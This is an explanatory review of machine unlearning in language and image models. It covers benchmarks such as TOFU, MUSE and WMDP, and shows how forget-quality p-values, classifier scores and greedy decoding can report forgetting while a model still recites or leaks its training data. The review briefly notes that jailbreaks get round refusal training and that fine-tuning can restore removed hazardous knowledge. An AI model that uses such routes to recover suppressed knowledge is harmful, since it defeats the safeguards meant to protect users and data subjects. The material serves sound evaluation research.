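# Why sample-level forget-quality metrics can mislead when judging machine unlearning in generative models

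## Unlearning, and what it means for a model to have forgotten

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on chosen data. Cao and Yang proposed the idea in 2015, and early work dealt mostly with classifiers, which sort each input into one of a few categories. Research has since spread to generative models, which write text or draw images. These are harder to check than classifiers because a chatbot, for example, can state one fact in hundreds of wordings, or decline to answer while the fact remains recoverable. Most tests of unlearning still score single outputs, and researchers disagree about how much a good score proves. Hughes (2026), in *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember*, describes a Microsoft Research study in which the encouraging picture from standard tests changed when the researchers altered the questions and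 prompted more strategically.

Papers on unlearning mostly use the same terms. The *forget set* is the training data whose influence should be removed, and the *retain set* is the rest of the training data. Training on both produces the *original model*, and applying an unlearning method to it produces the *unlearned model*. A *retrained model*, also called the "retain" or "retain-only" model, was never trained on the forget set.

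### Why remove data from a finished model

*A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) gives privacy, copyright and safety as the motives for unlearning. Privacy is the oldest of these. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and California's Consumer Privacy Act let people demand the deletion of their data, and language models sometimes recite personal details from their training text. EDPB (2024), an opinion of the European Data Protection Board, addresses questions from the Irish privacy regulator about personal data in AI models, such as when a model counts as anonymous. According to the law firm Fox Rothschild (2024), regulators' remedies under that opinion range from fines, through deleting particular people's data, to erasing the model itself. Requests also arrive one at a time. In *MUSE*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) describe two people who ask for deletion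 31 days apart. The GDPR allows 30 days for each request, so the developer cannot wait to handle both together.

Copyright holders have similar demands, and lawsuits such as *Tremblay v. OpenAI* have made them urgent. In the music business, AI firms already claim that they can remove songs from a model after training. In *Can AI Unlearn Music?*, Houghton (2026) is somewhat skeptical of this claim.

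The safety motive differs because nobody has asked for a particular document to be removed. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, want to remove knowledge that could help someone build a biological weapon or attack a computer network. Developers mostly rely on training models to refuse such requests, but users can get around a refusal with a crafted prompt (a "jailbreak"). A jailbreak could not extract knowledge the model did not have. Developers can also filter the training data beforehand, but a customer who fine-tunes the model (trains it further on their own data) may put the knowledge back. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can apply unlearning after the customer's fine-tuning.

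### Why not simply retrain

The obvious way to make a model forget data is to delete the data and retrain the model from scratch. For a language model, each removal request would require another pass over a corpus of perhaps trillions of words and word pieces. *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) describes this as computationally intractable for large language models, and nearly every paper in the field opens with a similar remark.

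One family of methods reduces the computation needed for retraining. SISA, the best known, splits the training data into shards, trains on them separately and stores intermediate checkpoints, so that a deletion request only requires retraining on the shards it affects. Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *Are we making progress in unlearning?*, point out that this saves no computation if the forget set has members in every shard. Models built from such parts may also perform worse. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes the overhead as prohibitive at the scale of large language models. Developers also have to plan for sharding before training starts, so the method doesn't help with a model that is already in use.

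That leaves *approximate unlearning*. An algorithm takes the original model and the forget set, usually with some of the retain set, and adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that training settles) for a small fraction of the cost. In the unlearning competition that Triantafillou and colleagues ran at the NeurIPS conference in 2023, entries had to finish in roughly a fifth of the time that retraining would take. Five approaches come up again and again:

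- Gradient ascent runs training backwards. Ordinary training lowers the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the training text, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives it. Gradient ascent raises the NLL of the forget set.
- Gradient difference does the same on the forget set while it continues ordinary training on the retain set, to limit the damage.
- Negative preference optimisation (NPO) is gradient ascent with a brake that comes on as the forget-set text becomes less likely.
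- Training towards refusals fine-tunes the model to answer forget-set questions with "I do not know the answer" or something like it. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, wrote a hundred variants of that sentence for the purpose.
- Concept erasure is the image version. As Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *UnlearnCanvas*, define it, the aim is to stop a text-to-image model from drawing a given concept on request, for instance the style of Van Gogh. The target is an abstraction, and finding the training pictures responsible for it can be difficult.

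The brake in NPO deserves a closer look, since the method often appears as the strong competitor in experiments. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, observed that gradient ascent does not know when to stop, so to speak: the push on the weights stays about as strong after the model has ceased to predict the unwanted text as before. The model drifts further and further off and ends up producing gibberish, which they call catastrophic collapse. NPO multiplies the push by a weight of 2r^β / (1 + r^β), where r is the text's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the original one, and β is a constant. At the start r is 1 and so is the weight. With β at 0.1, the value Lee and colleagues used, the weight has fallen to about 0.02 by the time a passage is 10^20 times less likely than it was. (That is less extreme than it sounds, because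 the probability of a long passage is a product of many factors.)

### One prompt, many possible answers

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For a given prompt it assigns a probability to every token that could come first, then to every token that could follow that one, and so on to the end of the answer. The probability of a whole answer is the product:

P(answer | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

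The model gives some probability to every possible answer, and these probabilities together are its *output distribution* for that prompt. A user normally reads a single answer, which depends on a decoding rule that someone can change without changing the model.

Suppose a model's training data said that the mother of Ilse Varga, an invented novelist, kept bees, and a developer has tried to make the model unlearn this. Asked what Varga's mother did for a living, the unlearned model begins "She was a" and gives the next word, which we can treat as one token, as "teacher" with probability 62%, "nurse" with 30% and "beekeeper" with 8%. The table shows how often each answer would appear under different decoding rules.

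| Decoding rule | teacher | nurse | beekeeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 62% | 30% | 8% |
| Greedy decoding | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 80% | 19% | 1% |
| Temperature 2 | 49% | 34% | 17% |
| Top-p, with p = 0.9 | 67% | 33% | 0% |

Sampling draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely next token, so the same prompt always gets the same answer. For longer texts, this may not be the most likely answer overall, since a likely first word can lead to an unlikely sentence. Temperature sampling raises each probability to the power 1/t and rescales the results to add up to one before drawing a token. At t = 0.5 the three probabilities are squared, which favours the most likely token, while a temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities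 add up to at least p, here "teacher" and "nurse" with 92% between them, and discards the rest.

Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, introduced top-p to improve generated prose. They found that searching for the most probable text sent the language model GPT-2 into repetitive loops, while plain sampling made it incoherent, because tens of thousands of individually unlikely tokens add up to a real chance of picking a bad one. Top-p discards this tail of unlikely tokens, which helps produce a readable story but is a problem when testing for forgetting, because someone who uses greedy decoding or top-p on the Varga question will never see the word "beekeeper", however often they ask. Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, therefore use plain sampling when they measure a language model's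 output distribution.

Image models also have output distributions. The usual kind, a diffusion model, starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by the prompt, so different starting noise produces a different picture. Calculating the exact probability of any one picture takes far too much computation, so researchers have to approximate it.

### Forgetting and keeping quiet

The usual standard for unlearning is a comparison: the unlearned model should be indistinguishable from a retrained one. *Unlearning What Matters* (2026) still calls retraining the gold standard, and Cho and colleagues use the same phrase. The formal version in Triantafillou and colleagues borrows from differential privacy, a theory that limits how much any one person's data can affect a published result. For every set R of possible models, it requires that

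Pr[retrained model in R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[unlearned model in R] + δ

and that the same hold with the two models exchanged. Small values of ε and δ mean close agreement. If δ is 0 and ε is 0.1, no property of the finished model can be more than about 10.5% likelier under one procedure than under the other. If both are 0, unlearning is *exact*. Nobody can generally derive these numbers for the approximate methods in use, so Triantafillou and colleagues estimate ε from the other side, by building classifiers that try to tell unlearned models from retrained ones and recording how often they succeed.

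A weaker aim is that the model should never output the data. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Generative Model Unlearning*, define success for generative models in roughly this way, and they doubt that a retrained model can serve as a standard for them. A model can meet this weaker aim and still fall far short of matching a retrained model. If a retrained model would answer "beekeeper" 2% of the time, as one rural occupation among many, then a model that never produces the word behaves differently from one that never saw the data. Refusals are the clearest case. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, note that a blanket refusal can push ROUGE, a common score for word overlap with a reference answer, almost to zero, whereas a retrained model may well give a partly correct answer and score higher.

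Unlearning can expose a record by making it too unlikely under the model. Lee and colleagues give the example of a hospital that removes a patient's record from a diagnostic model. An outsider who can measure the record's NLL may find that it is much higher than the NLL of records the model never trained on. This difference reveals that the record was once in the training data, and therefore that the patient had the disease. A model retrained without the record would not give it an abnormally high NLL.

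Yoon and colleagues want to reserve the word "unlearning" for the strict, comparative sense and use other names for the rest, such as suppression, knowledge editing or refusal. Their distinction is useful even to readers who accept the looser usage, because it reminds them to check whether researchers reporting success compared the model with a retrained one or only checked that it no longer gives a certain answer. The main benchmarks differ on this point.

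### The test beds

*Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) describes *TOFU* as the de facto testbed for language models. It consists of 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictitious authors, whom Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 invent so that no other source of the facts would exist. They fine-tune an ordinary pretrained model on all 200 authors and then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of them (1%, 5% or 10% of the data). A "retrained" model here is just the same pretrained model fine-tuned on the remaining authors, and the scale is small enough that anyone with a couple of good graphics cards can make one.

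*MUSE* uses real text. One half has BBC news articles from after August 2023, with 0.8 million tokens to forget and 1.6 million to retain. The other has the Harry Potter novels as its forget set and pages from a fan wiki as its retain set, on the reasoning that a model could lose the books and still know about the characters. Lee and colleagues score three things that matter to the data's owner, which are whether the model recites the text, whether it can answer questions about it, and whether an outsider can detect that the text was in the training set. They score three more that matter to the company running the model, which are how well it keeps its general usefulness, handles larger forget sets and handles repeated requests. Of eight methods tested on models with seven billion parameters, only one avoided severe leakage on the detection test. Yoon and colleagues point out that *MUSE*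 compares the detection result with that of a retrained model, but treats lower scores as better for recitation and question-answering.

The published version of *The WMDP Benchmark* (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. An unlearning method does well if the model's accuracy on these questions drops while its accuracy on general-knowledge exams holds up. The benchmark includes no retrained model for comparison. Researchers still use it this way. For example, *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) uses specialist papers as the forget set and Wikipedia text as the retain set, then reports the two accuracies. Under the strict definition, WMDP measures suppression, but that may be what one wants when the purpose is to keep dangerous help away from malicious users.

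*UnlearnCanvas* is an unlearning benchmark for image models, as *TOFU* is for text models. Zhang, Fan and colleagues took photographs of 20 kinds of object and used software to redraw each in 60 artistic styles. They fine-tuned the image model Stable Diffusion on the results, applied an unlearning method to one style or object, and used a separately trained classifier to check whether new pictures still showed it. They chose artificial styles because these are easier to classify. A classifier trained on real paintings recognised the intended style in only 56.7% of generated images, against 98% for the styles in *UnlearnCanvas*. The classifier can therefore reliably identify which style a picture resembles, but the test does not compare the unlearned model with a retrained one.

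### Three things called "distribution"

Papers on unlearning often report that two distributions match, or fail to, and they do not all mean the same kind of distribution.

In the formal definition above, the distribution is over *models*. A random seed sets the initial weights and the order of the training data, so a hundred training runs with different seeds give a hundred slightly different models. For the NeurIPS competition, Triantafillou and colleagues trained many models with different seeds, applied unlearning to some and retrained others, and ran the same forget-set photograph through all of them. They computed one number per model from its confidence in the correct label, then compared the spread of numbers from the unlearned models with the spread from the retrained ones. Maini and colleagues, who say this procedure uses more than 500 copies of a model, rule it out for language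 models because it would take too much compute.

Cho and colleagues compare *outputs*. They hold the two models and the prompt fixed and draw 100 answers to each question from each model, so the variation comes from sampling. This is the distribution in the Varga table, and the term "output distribution" properly applies only to it.

*TOFU*'s forget quality, the score that most of the argument concerns, compares two models' scores across a set of questions. With two authors to forget there are 40 questions, and each model gets one number per question, based on the probabilities it gives to a few prewritten answers. A statistical test then checks whether the unlearned model's 40 numbers look like the retrained model's, and forget quality is the logarithm of the resulting p-value. Neither model has to generate an answer. The test also doesn't match the numbers by question, so swapping the unlearned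 model's scores on two questions would not change the result.

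## How forget-quality scores are computed, and how the reference answer changes them

TOFU's forget quality is the p-value of a statistical test, or in some papers the logarithm of that p-value. The test compares two models' truth ratios, which are scores that depend heavily on the ready-made answers the evaluator chooses.

### The truth ratio

Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 write extra reference answers for each question so they could catch models that have stopped reciting a training sentence but still prefer the right answer to a wrong one. One reference answer paraphrases the true answer, and five more keep the paraphrase's template but get the fact wrong. For a question about the genre Carmen Montenegro, one of the invented authors, writes in, the paraphrase gives historical fiction and a false answer gives romance.

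The evaluator feeds the model the question followed by one of these answers and records the answer's probability. Long answers have lower probabilities than short ones simply because they contain more tokens, so Maini and colleagues correct for length:

s(answer) = P(answer | question)^(1 / number of tokens)

This is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. The truth ratio for the question is then

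R = (average of s over the false answers) / s(paraphrase)

Suppose that a model trained on Montenegro's biography has s = 0.6 for the paraphrase and an average of 0.3 for the false answers. Its truth ratio is 0.5. A model that was never trained on her biography should give historical fiction and romance more similar scores, so its ratio should be nearer 1. *Nullify* (2026) reports a similar pattern on two TOFU forget sets, where the original model's ratios peak at about 0.57 and the retrained model's centre on 0.90 and 0.91.

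Using a ratio also removes some noise. Two models retrained without the data but with different random seeds may give the same sentence different probabilities, and the division cancels part of that difference.

Papers define the truth ratio differently, so the formulas need checking before values are compared. *Replay What Matters* (2026) uses a geometric mean in the numerator, which a single very unlikely false answer lowers sharply. For example, scores of 0.5 and 0.02 have an average of 0.26 but a geometric mean of 0.1. In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) divide the paraphrase's probability by the sum of the paraphrase's and the false answer's probabilities, so a high value means the model retains the fact. They also report that Maini and colleagues use the smaller of the ratio and its inverse. Under that rule, a model gets 0.5 whether it assigns the false answers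 twice the probability of the truth or half of it.

### From truth ratios to a p-value

The next step is a two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test. For each model, let F(x) be the share of questions whose truth ratio is x or less. The test looks for the value of x at which the two models' shares differ most:

D = maximum over x of |F_unlearned(x) − F_retrained(x)|

D is 0 if the two sets of ratios are identical. It is 1 if every ratio from one model lies below every ratio from the other. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as D if both sets had come from the same distribution. When both models answer for the same n questions, the formula that Maini and colleagues give reduces to

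p ≈ 2 × exp(−n × D²)

with a ceiling of 1. Maini and colleagues use the conventional threshold of 0.05. Below it, they conclude that the unlearned model differs detectably from the retrained one. They preferred this test to a t-test because a t-test compares only averages. In papers that report the logarithm of p, a perfect score is 0.

A high p-value means the test did not detect a difference, either because the difference is small or because there were too few questions to detect it. The n in the exponent makes this a practical problem for TOFU, whose three forget sets have 40, 200 and 400 questions. To check their metric, Maini and colleagues scored a seven-billion-parameter Llama-2 model that had learned all 200 authors and undergone no unlearning. The table gives its p-values, the gap D that each implies, and the gap at which p would equal 0.05.

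| Forget set | Questions | p-value of the original model | Gap D | Gap at which p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40 | 5.0 × 10^−4 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| 5% | 200 | 4.7 × 10^−15 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| 10% | 400 | 1.1 × 10^−19 | 0.33 | 0.10 |

The model has forgotten nothing in any of the three rows. Its gap from the retrained model is largest on the 1% set, yet the p-value there indicates the closest match of the three, by about eleven orders of magnitude.

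The same thing can happen to an unlearning method. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (Turani, Parraga and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that leaves the model's weights unchanged and alters its internal activations when a question resembles the forget set. For a one-billion-parameter model, the paper reports a p-value of 0.77 on the 1% set, a clear pass, and 0.0014 on the 5% set, a clear failure. Yet the gap D behind these p-values only grows from about 0.15 to about 0.19. With 200 questions, a gap of 0.15 would also have failed, at p ≈ 0.02. Forget quality therefore measures how detectable a difference is, and is a poor guide to its size.

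Low p-values can also mislead, because a model that never saw the forget data can get one. Maini and colleagues scored the plain pretrained Llama-2, which had never seen a TOFU author. Its p-values were 0.165, 0.030 and 0.003 on the 1%, 5% and 10% sets. They count these as high enough to confirm that the metric works, but two of the three are below their own threshold. The test may have been detecting that the pretrained model had also never seen TOFU's style of question and answer. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) describes a similar problem with other two-sample tests, in an experiment on forgetting ten images. The tests could distinguish a retrained model from other models that had also never seen the images but had trained with a different batch size and for half as many steps. This problem did not appear when Maini and colleagues compared retrained models, fine-tuned on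 90%, 95% and 99% of the TOFU authors. The p-values on authors that none of the models had seen ranged from 0.77 to 0.99.

### Matching scores, different answers

Researchers sometimes treat a good forget-quality score as evidence about what a model outputs. *Nullify*, for example, presents a method that steers a model's activations and reaches p-values of 0.96 and 0.58 on the 5% and 10% forget sets. The paper cites these as evidence of "distributional indistinguishability" from the retrained model, but the distributions compared are those of the truth ratios. In the paper's sample outputs, the steered model declines to answer questions about the forgotten authors, whereas Cho and colleagues found that a retrained TOFU model tends to offer a plausible guess. A reader could tell the two models' answers apart, but the KS test cannot detect this difference because it uses only the probabilities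 of six prepared sentences per question, and "I do not know" is not among them.

Some models that refuse to answer do score poorly on forget quality. Turani and colleagues added an instruction to the prompt telling the model to refuse whenever someone asked about a forgotten author. The p-value was 0.003 on the 1% set and 5.9 × 10^−14 on the 5% set, because the instruction left the model's preference for the true answers largely intact.

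Maini and colleagues warned that a model that has collapsed into random words may assign similarly low probabilities to true and false answers, which gives it truth ratios like those of a retrained model. This does not always happen. For example, a Llama-2 with random weights got a p-value of 2.4 × 10^−19 on the 10% set, which clearly distinguished it from a retrained model. To catch the collapsed models that forget quality misses, Maini and colleagues relied on TOFU's second score, model utility, which combines nine measurements on the retained authors, real authors and general facts. A collapsed model should do badly on all of these.

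That safeguard works only if the collapse is general. Cho and colleagues tested a method called inverted hinge loss, which came close to the best possible values on both forget quality and model utility when unlearning 10% of TOFU. When asked about the profession of a forgotten author's father, the model answered with "the" over and over. Model utility leaves out the forget set, so gibberish that appears only in answers about the forgotten authors doesn't lower either score. In their version of the benchmark, Dorna and colleagues have since added a classifier that separately checks whether answers to forget-set questions read as normal text.

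### The same model scored on two wordings

Cho and colleagues showed how much the choice of reference answer affects forget quality. They fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on all of TOFU, then used gradient ascent to unlearn the 1% forget set, which improved forget quality from −20.73 to −5.03. When they recalculated forget quality for the same unlearned model, using the original answer from the training data instead of the paraphrase, it fell to −31.05.

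The negative log-likelihoods (NLLs) behind these numbers explain the drop. The unlearned and retrained models had broadly similar NLLs on the paraphrases, but the unlearned model's NLLs on the original answers were close to zero, which means it still assigned very high probability to the training sentences. It also still produced them. When Cho and colleagues asked what the parents of Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, one of the forgotten authors, did for a living, the model repeated the training data word for word, saying that his father was a florist and his mother a game developer. They found a similar drop between the two wordings when unlearning 10% of TOFU.

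A model can do this because the truth ratio doesn't include the sentence it was trained on. Suppose the training data for the invented novelist Ilse Varga contained the sentence "Her mother kept bees." After unlearning, the model still leaks that exact sentence in nine answers out of ten. It spreads the remaining probability evenly over other sentences, so "Varga's mother worked as a beekeeper" is no more likely than "Varga's mother worked as a teacher". Its truth ratio is therefore 1, the value expected from a model that knows nothing about her.

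Cho and colleagues describe the reported numbers as base-10 logarithms, but −31.05 is then impossible if each model has one truth ratio for each of the 40 questions. With 40 truth ratios per model, the smallest exact p-value is 2 divided by the number of ways to choose 40 items from 80, or about 10^−22.7. The value would be possible if the logarithms were natural or if the test used more truth ratios.

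The unlearned model fails TOFU's own test whichever logarithm base was used. A forget quality of −5.03 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.0065 with natural logarithms and 0.000009 with base-10 ones, both well below 0.05. Cho and colleagues' complaint applies to how people usually use the score, which is to rank methods by how far they raise it. In this case the score rose a long way even though the model still recited its training data.

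Maini and colleagues avoided using the original wording as the reference answer because fine-tuning inflates the probability of the exact training sentence far beyond that of other ways to state the same fact. Scoring the original tests whether the model can still recite a text, while scoring a paraphrase tests whether it still favours the fact in new words. A novelist whose book is in the forget set may care mostly about recitation, but someone who wants their medical history removed needs the model to pass both tests. Adding more reference answers would help, but Cho and colleagues doubt that any fixed list would be enough, because so many wordings can carry the same information. They propose a measure called FADE, which compares text the models generate.

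### Image models: a classifier instead of a reference answer

Image models have no reference sentence to score, so *UnlearnCanvas* uses its style classifier. If a model should have unlearned Van Gogh's style, its *unlearn accuracy* is the percentage of images generated from Van Gogh-style prompts that the classifier does not label as Van Gogh. A score near 100% counts as success.

Cho and colleagues applied this metric to Stable Diffusion. The original model scored 0% for Van Gogh and a model retrained without the style scored 99%, so the metric does separate a model that knows the style from one that doesn't. It also gives useful information about SalUn, one of four unlearning methods tested, which scored only 26%. EDiff and ESD scored 98% and 100%, about the same as the retrained model, but their pictures look quite different. Both methods teach the model to ignore the style named in the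 prompt, and they produce images with hardly any style. The retrained model responds to the unfamiliar name with a recognisable style of its own, heavy on browns and blues with wavy backgrounds. Unlearn accuracy doesn't capture this difference because it counts every picture not labelled Van Gogh as an equal success. Cho and colleagues accept that passing the classifier may be necessary for successful unlearning, but argue that it isn't sufficient.

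To check whether a model reproduces particular training pictures, evaluators can compare each generated image with the training image it might copy. One way is to convert both images into lists of numbers that describe their visual features, calculate how similar the lists are, and count the generated images that score above some threshold. The training image then serves the same purpose as TOFU's reference answer. The count depends on the threshold and on which features the evaluator chose, so a cropped or recoloured copy may score just below the threshold and not be counted.

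### Testing the metrics on models with a known history

The examples so far show that sample-level metrics can fail. Testing them on models with known training histories can show how often. Dorna and colleagues, three of whom also worked on TOFU, trained 30 models on information about the 20 authors in the 10% forget set and another 30 without it. They varied the material so that a metric could not succeed by recognising one format. Some models learned the facts from biographies, others from questions and answers or paraphrases, and the models without the facts trained on similar text about other things.

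They call a metric *faithful* to the extent that it separates the two groups. They measure this as the probability that a randomly chosen model with the facts scores higher than a randomly chosen model without them, so guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect metric would give 1.

They then tested *robustness* on a pool of about 400 unlearned models. For each metric, they kept the models whose scores indicated forgetting and that had lost no more than 20% of their general usefulness. One test rounds each model's weights to four bits (quantization), which should not bring back information that is really gone. A metric loses points if its measure of the model's knowledge rises sharply after rounding. The other test trains the unlearned model and a retrained model on the forget set and compares how quickly their scores rise. If the unlearned model's score rises twice as much, the metric gets 0.5,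 on the reasoning that the model must have kept some knowledge that the metric did not detect before this training. The overall mark is the harmonic mean of faithfulness and robustness.

Extraction strength, the best of the twelve metrics overall, measures how much of a reference answer the model can complete unaided. If the model needs the first 5 tokens of a 20-token answer to reproduce the rest, its extraction strength is 0.75. Dorna and colleagues' version of the truth ratio had the highest faithfulness score, 0.95, but scored only 0.43 on relearning. Both metrics score fixed answers one at a time. Despite their faults, they usually detect when a model has learned the data.

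Forget quality was not among the twelve. *Open-MMUnlearning* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing it. The paper repeats the exercise with LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about pictures, and includes the KS test alongside twelve other metrics. The KS test separated models with and without the data almost perfectly, at 0.991. BLEU, which counts the word sequences that a generated answer shares with the reference answer, ranked first overall. The table compares some of the results.

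| Metric | Faithfulness, Dorna and colleagues | Overall, Dorna and colleagues | Faithfulness, Chen and colleagues | Overall, Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.85 | – | – |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| ROUGE (word overlap) | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| BLEU (word overlap) | – | – | 0.91 | 0.95 |
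| KS test | – | – | 0.99 | 0.89 |

This is the best evidence for sample-level metrics, and it is fairly strong. A faithfulness of 0.991 strongly suggests that forget quality measures something of interest. But the rankings don't carry over well between settings. The truth ratio ranked first of twelve for faithfulness in the text experiment and eighth of thirteen in the image experiment.

A more serious limitation is that the faithfulness tests use only models that either trained on the data or didn't. None of them has undergone gradient ascent or any other procedure that makes particular answers less likely, which is the situation in which Cho and colleagues found the score misleading. A metric could classify all of these models correctly and still be wrong about a model that has learned to avoid a few sentences. The robustness tests do use unlearned models, but they check whether a metric's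 result holds after a disturbance, with no independent evidence that the result was right. Dorna and colleagues expect that future versions will need models built to fool the metrics.

Chen and colleagues' own comparison of unlearning methods includes a "Forget Quality" column, which is an average of several metrics, not TOFU's p-value. The original model, before any unlearning, scores 0.687, the retrained model scores 0.696, and gradient ascent scores 0.774. Eight of the ten unlearning methods score higher than the retrained model, so a developer who picked a method by this column would not be selecting for resemblance to a model that never saw the data.

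### Replacing the p-value with a distance

Cong, Song and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Remain After Forgetting?*, keep the truth ratio but drop the p-value. Their unlearning method, EASE, estimates how much the forget set contributes to each of the model's predictions and subtracts that amount. To show that the result resembles a retrained model, they take the logarithms of the truth ratios on TOFU's 5% forget set, smooth them into a curve P for the retrained model and a curve Q for the unlearned one, and calculate the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

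KL(P ‖ Q) = ∫ P(x) × log(P(x) / Q(x)) dx

The divergence is 0 when the curves coincide and becomes large when Q gives little weight to values that are common under P. EASE had a divergence of 0.016, compared with 0.050 for ULD and 0.268 for SimNPO, two competing methods. The 95% confidence intervals for EASE (0.013 to 0.078) and ULD (0.025 to 0.132) overlap, and Cong and colleagues say they cannot claim a significant difference in every comparison. SimNPO's interval starts at 0.164, above the upper ends of both.

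A divergence has an advantage over a p-value because it estimates the size of the difference. Adding questions makes the estimate more precise without pushing it towards failure. The curves describe only how two models score the same prepared sentences, so they do not justify Cong and colleagues' description of the result as "direct distribution-level evidence" that EASE behaves like the retrained model and does not drift towards made-up answers. The Varga model that recites its training sentence nine times in ten could still have a divergence of 0.

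The same paper also reports ordinary forget quality in this setting, with p-values of 0.99 for SimNPO, 0.92 for EASE and 0.73 for ULD. SimNPO is therefore the closest of the three to the retrained model by forget quality and the furthest by KL divergence, although both statistics use truth ratios on the same forget set. A likely reason is that the KS test measures only the largest gap between cumulative shares, which a few extreme questions hardly affect, while the logarithm in the KL divergence gives those questions a lot of weight.

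## One answer against the whole range of answers

Forget quality uses only the probabilities of prepared sentences. Other common tests compare the unlearned model's own answer with the truth, but most collect only one answer per question, by greedy decoding. This makes the results easy to reproduce but ignores every other answer the model might have given. The unlearned model in the Varga example answers "teacher" with probability 62% and "beekeeper" with probability 8%. It would pass a greedy test every time, but under plain sampling about one user in twelve would learn that Varga's mother was a beekeeper.

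Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, give examples from the news half of MUSE. They asked a model which bus route would replace route 666 to Hel, in Poland. After unlearning with NPO, its greedy answer was a scrap of text about debris, but at least one of 64 sampled answers gave the right number, 669. One unlikely token can be enough to set off a leak like this, because each token changes the probabilities of those that follow. The answer to another question was a price, £45.50. After the pound sign, an unlearned model gave the token "4" a probability of only 18%, but once "4" had come up, the probability of continuing correctly rose to 64% and later to 86%. (These figures average just two leaking answers out of 500 samples.)

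On TOFU such cases are common. Reisizadeh and colleagues count an answer as a leak if a classifier judges that it implies the reference answer. They took the 400 questions of the 10% forget set and sorted them by whether an unlearned model's greedy answer leaked. To judge by the totals, this was the NPO model. It passed on 81% of the questions, but when they sampled, those same questions leaked in 10.7% of answers on average. The 19% of questions that had failed now leaked in only 62.4% of answers, since sampling sometimes misses the most likely answer too. The two changes nearly cancel:

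0.81 × 10.7% + 0.19 × 62.4% ≈ 20.5%

An evaluator who replaced greedy decoding with an average over many samples would see the leak rate rise from 19.0% to 20.5% and might conclude that decoding hardly matters.

### How many answers to draw

If each sampled answer leaks with probability p, the chance that at least one of k answers leaks is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For p = 1% and k = 128, that chance is 72%.

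An evaluator who has seen no leak instead needs to know how high p could still be. If the true rate were 3%, 100 draws would contain no leak slightly less than 5% of the time, so 100 clean draws rule out rates above about 3% with 95% confidence but give little information about lower rates. The table gives both calculations for several numbers of draws.

| Draws | Chance of seeing an answer that has probability 1% | Highest leak rate still possible after no leaks (95% confidence) | The same at 99% confidence |
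|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 95% | 99% |
| 100 | 63% | 3.0% | 4.5% |
| 128 | 72% | 2.3% | 3.5% |
| 200 | 87% | 1.5% | 2.3% |
| 1,024 | over 99.9% | 0.29% | 0.45% |

Even the first row doesn't apply to a greedy answer, because a greedy answer isn't a random draw. A model could leak in most of its samples and still pass the greedy test. Suppose 40% of its answers begin with "Her" and always get the occupation wrong, while the rest begin with one of three other words, 20% each, and always get it right. The model leaks in 60% of samples, but greedy decoding picks "Her" because it is the most likely first word, so the greedy answer gets the occupation wrong and the model passes.

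### Putting a ceiling on the leak rate

Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, present a framework in which the evaluator draws n answers to one question, gives each a leakage score between 0 and 1, and computes a statistic from the n scores. Some of these statistics come with a guarantee that holds with probability 1 − α, whatever the model's output distribution.

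The simplest is for yes-or-no scores. If S of the n answers leak, the *binary leakage bound* is

M_bin = B(1 − α; S + 1, n − S)

Here B(q; a, b) is the q-quantile of the beta distribution with parameters a and b. The bound is the standard Clopper–Pearson upper limit for a proportion. When S is 0, it simplifies to 1 − α^(1/n), the formula used for the last two columns of the table above.

For graded scores such as ROUGE, the *general leakage bound* limits the probability that the next answer scores above some level x:

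M_gen(x) = (share of the n answers scoring above x) + √(ln(1/α) / 2n)

The bound on the share of answers scoring above x holds for every x at once, but it is much looser than the binary bound. With 1,024 samples and α at 0.01, it adds 4.7 percentage points to the observed share. If no sampled answer scored above x, the bound would be 4.7%, ten times the binary bound for the same data. Reducing the added term to one point would take about 23,000 samples. An evaluator who fixes x before looking at the data can treat "above x" as a yes-or-no score and use the binary bound instead. Scholten and colleagues also bound the mean and standard deviation of the scores. With 1,024 samples, their upper bound on the mean is at least five points above the sample mean.

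They tested a Llama-2 model that Eldan and Russinovich had fine-tuned to forget Harry Potter. They asked it questions about the books and counted an answer as a leak if it contained the right keyword. Under greedy decoding, the unlearning appeared to have worked, but for 38% of the questions the binary bound on the probability of a leak was above 10%.

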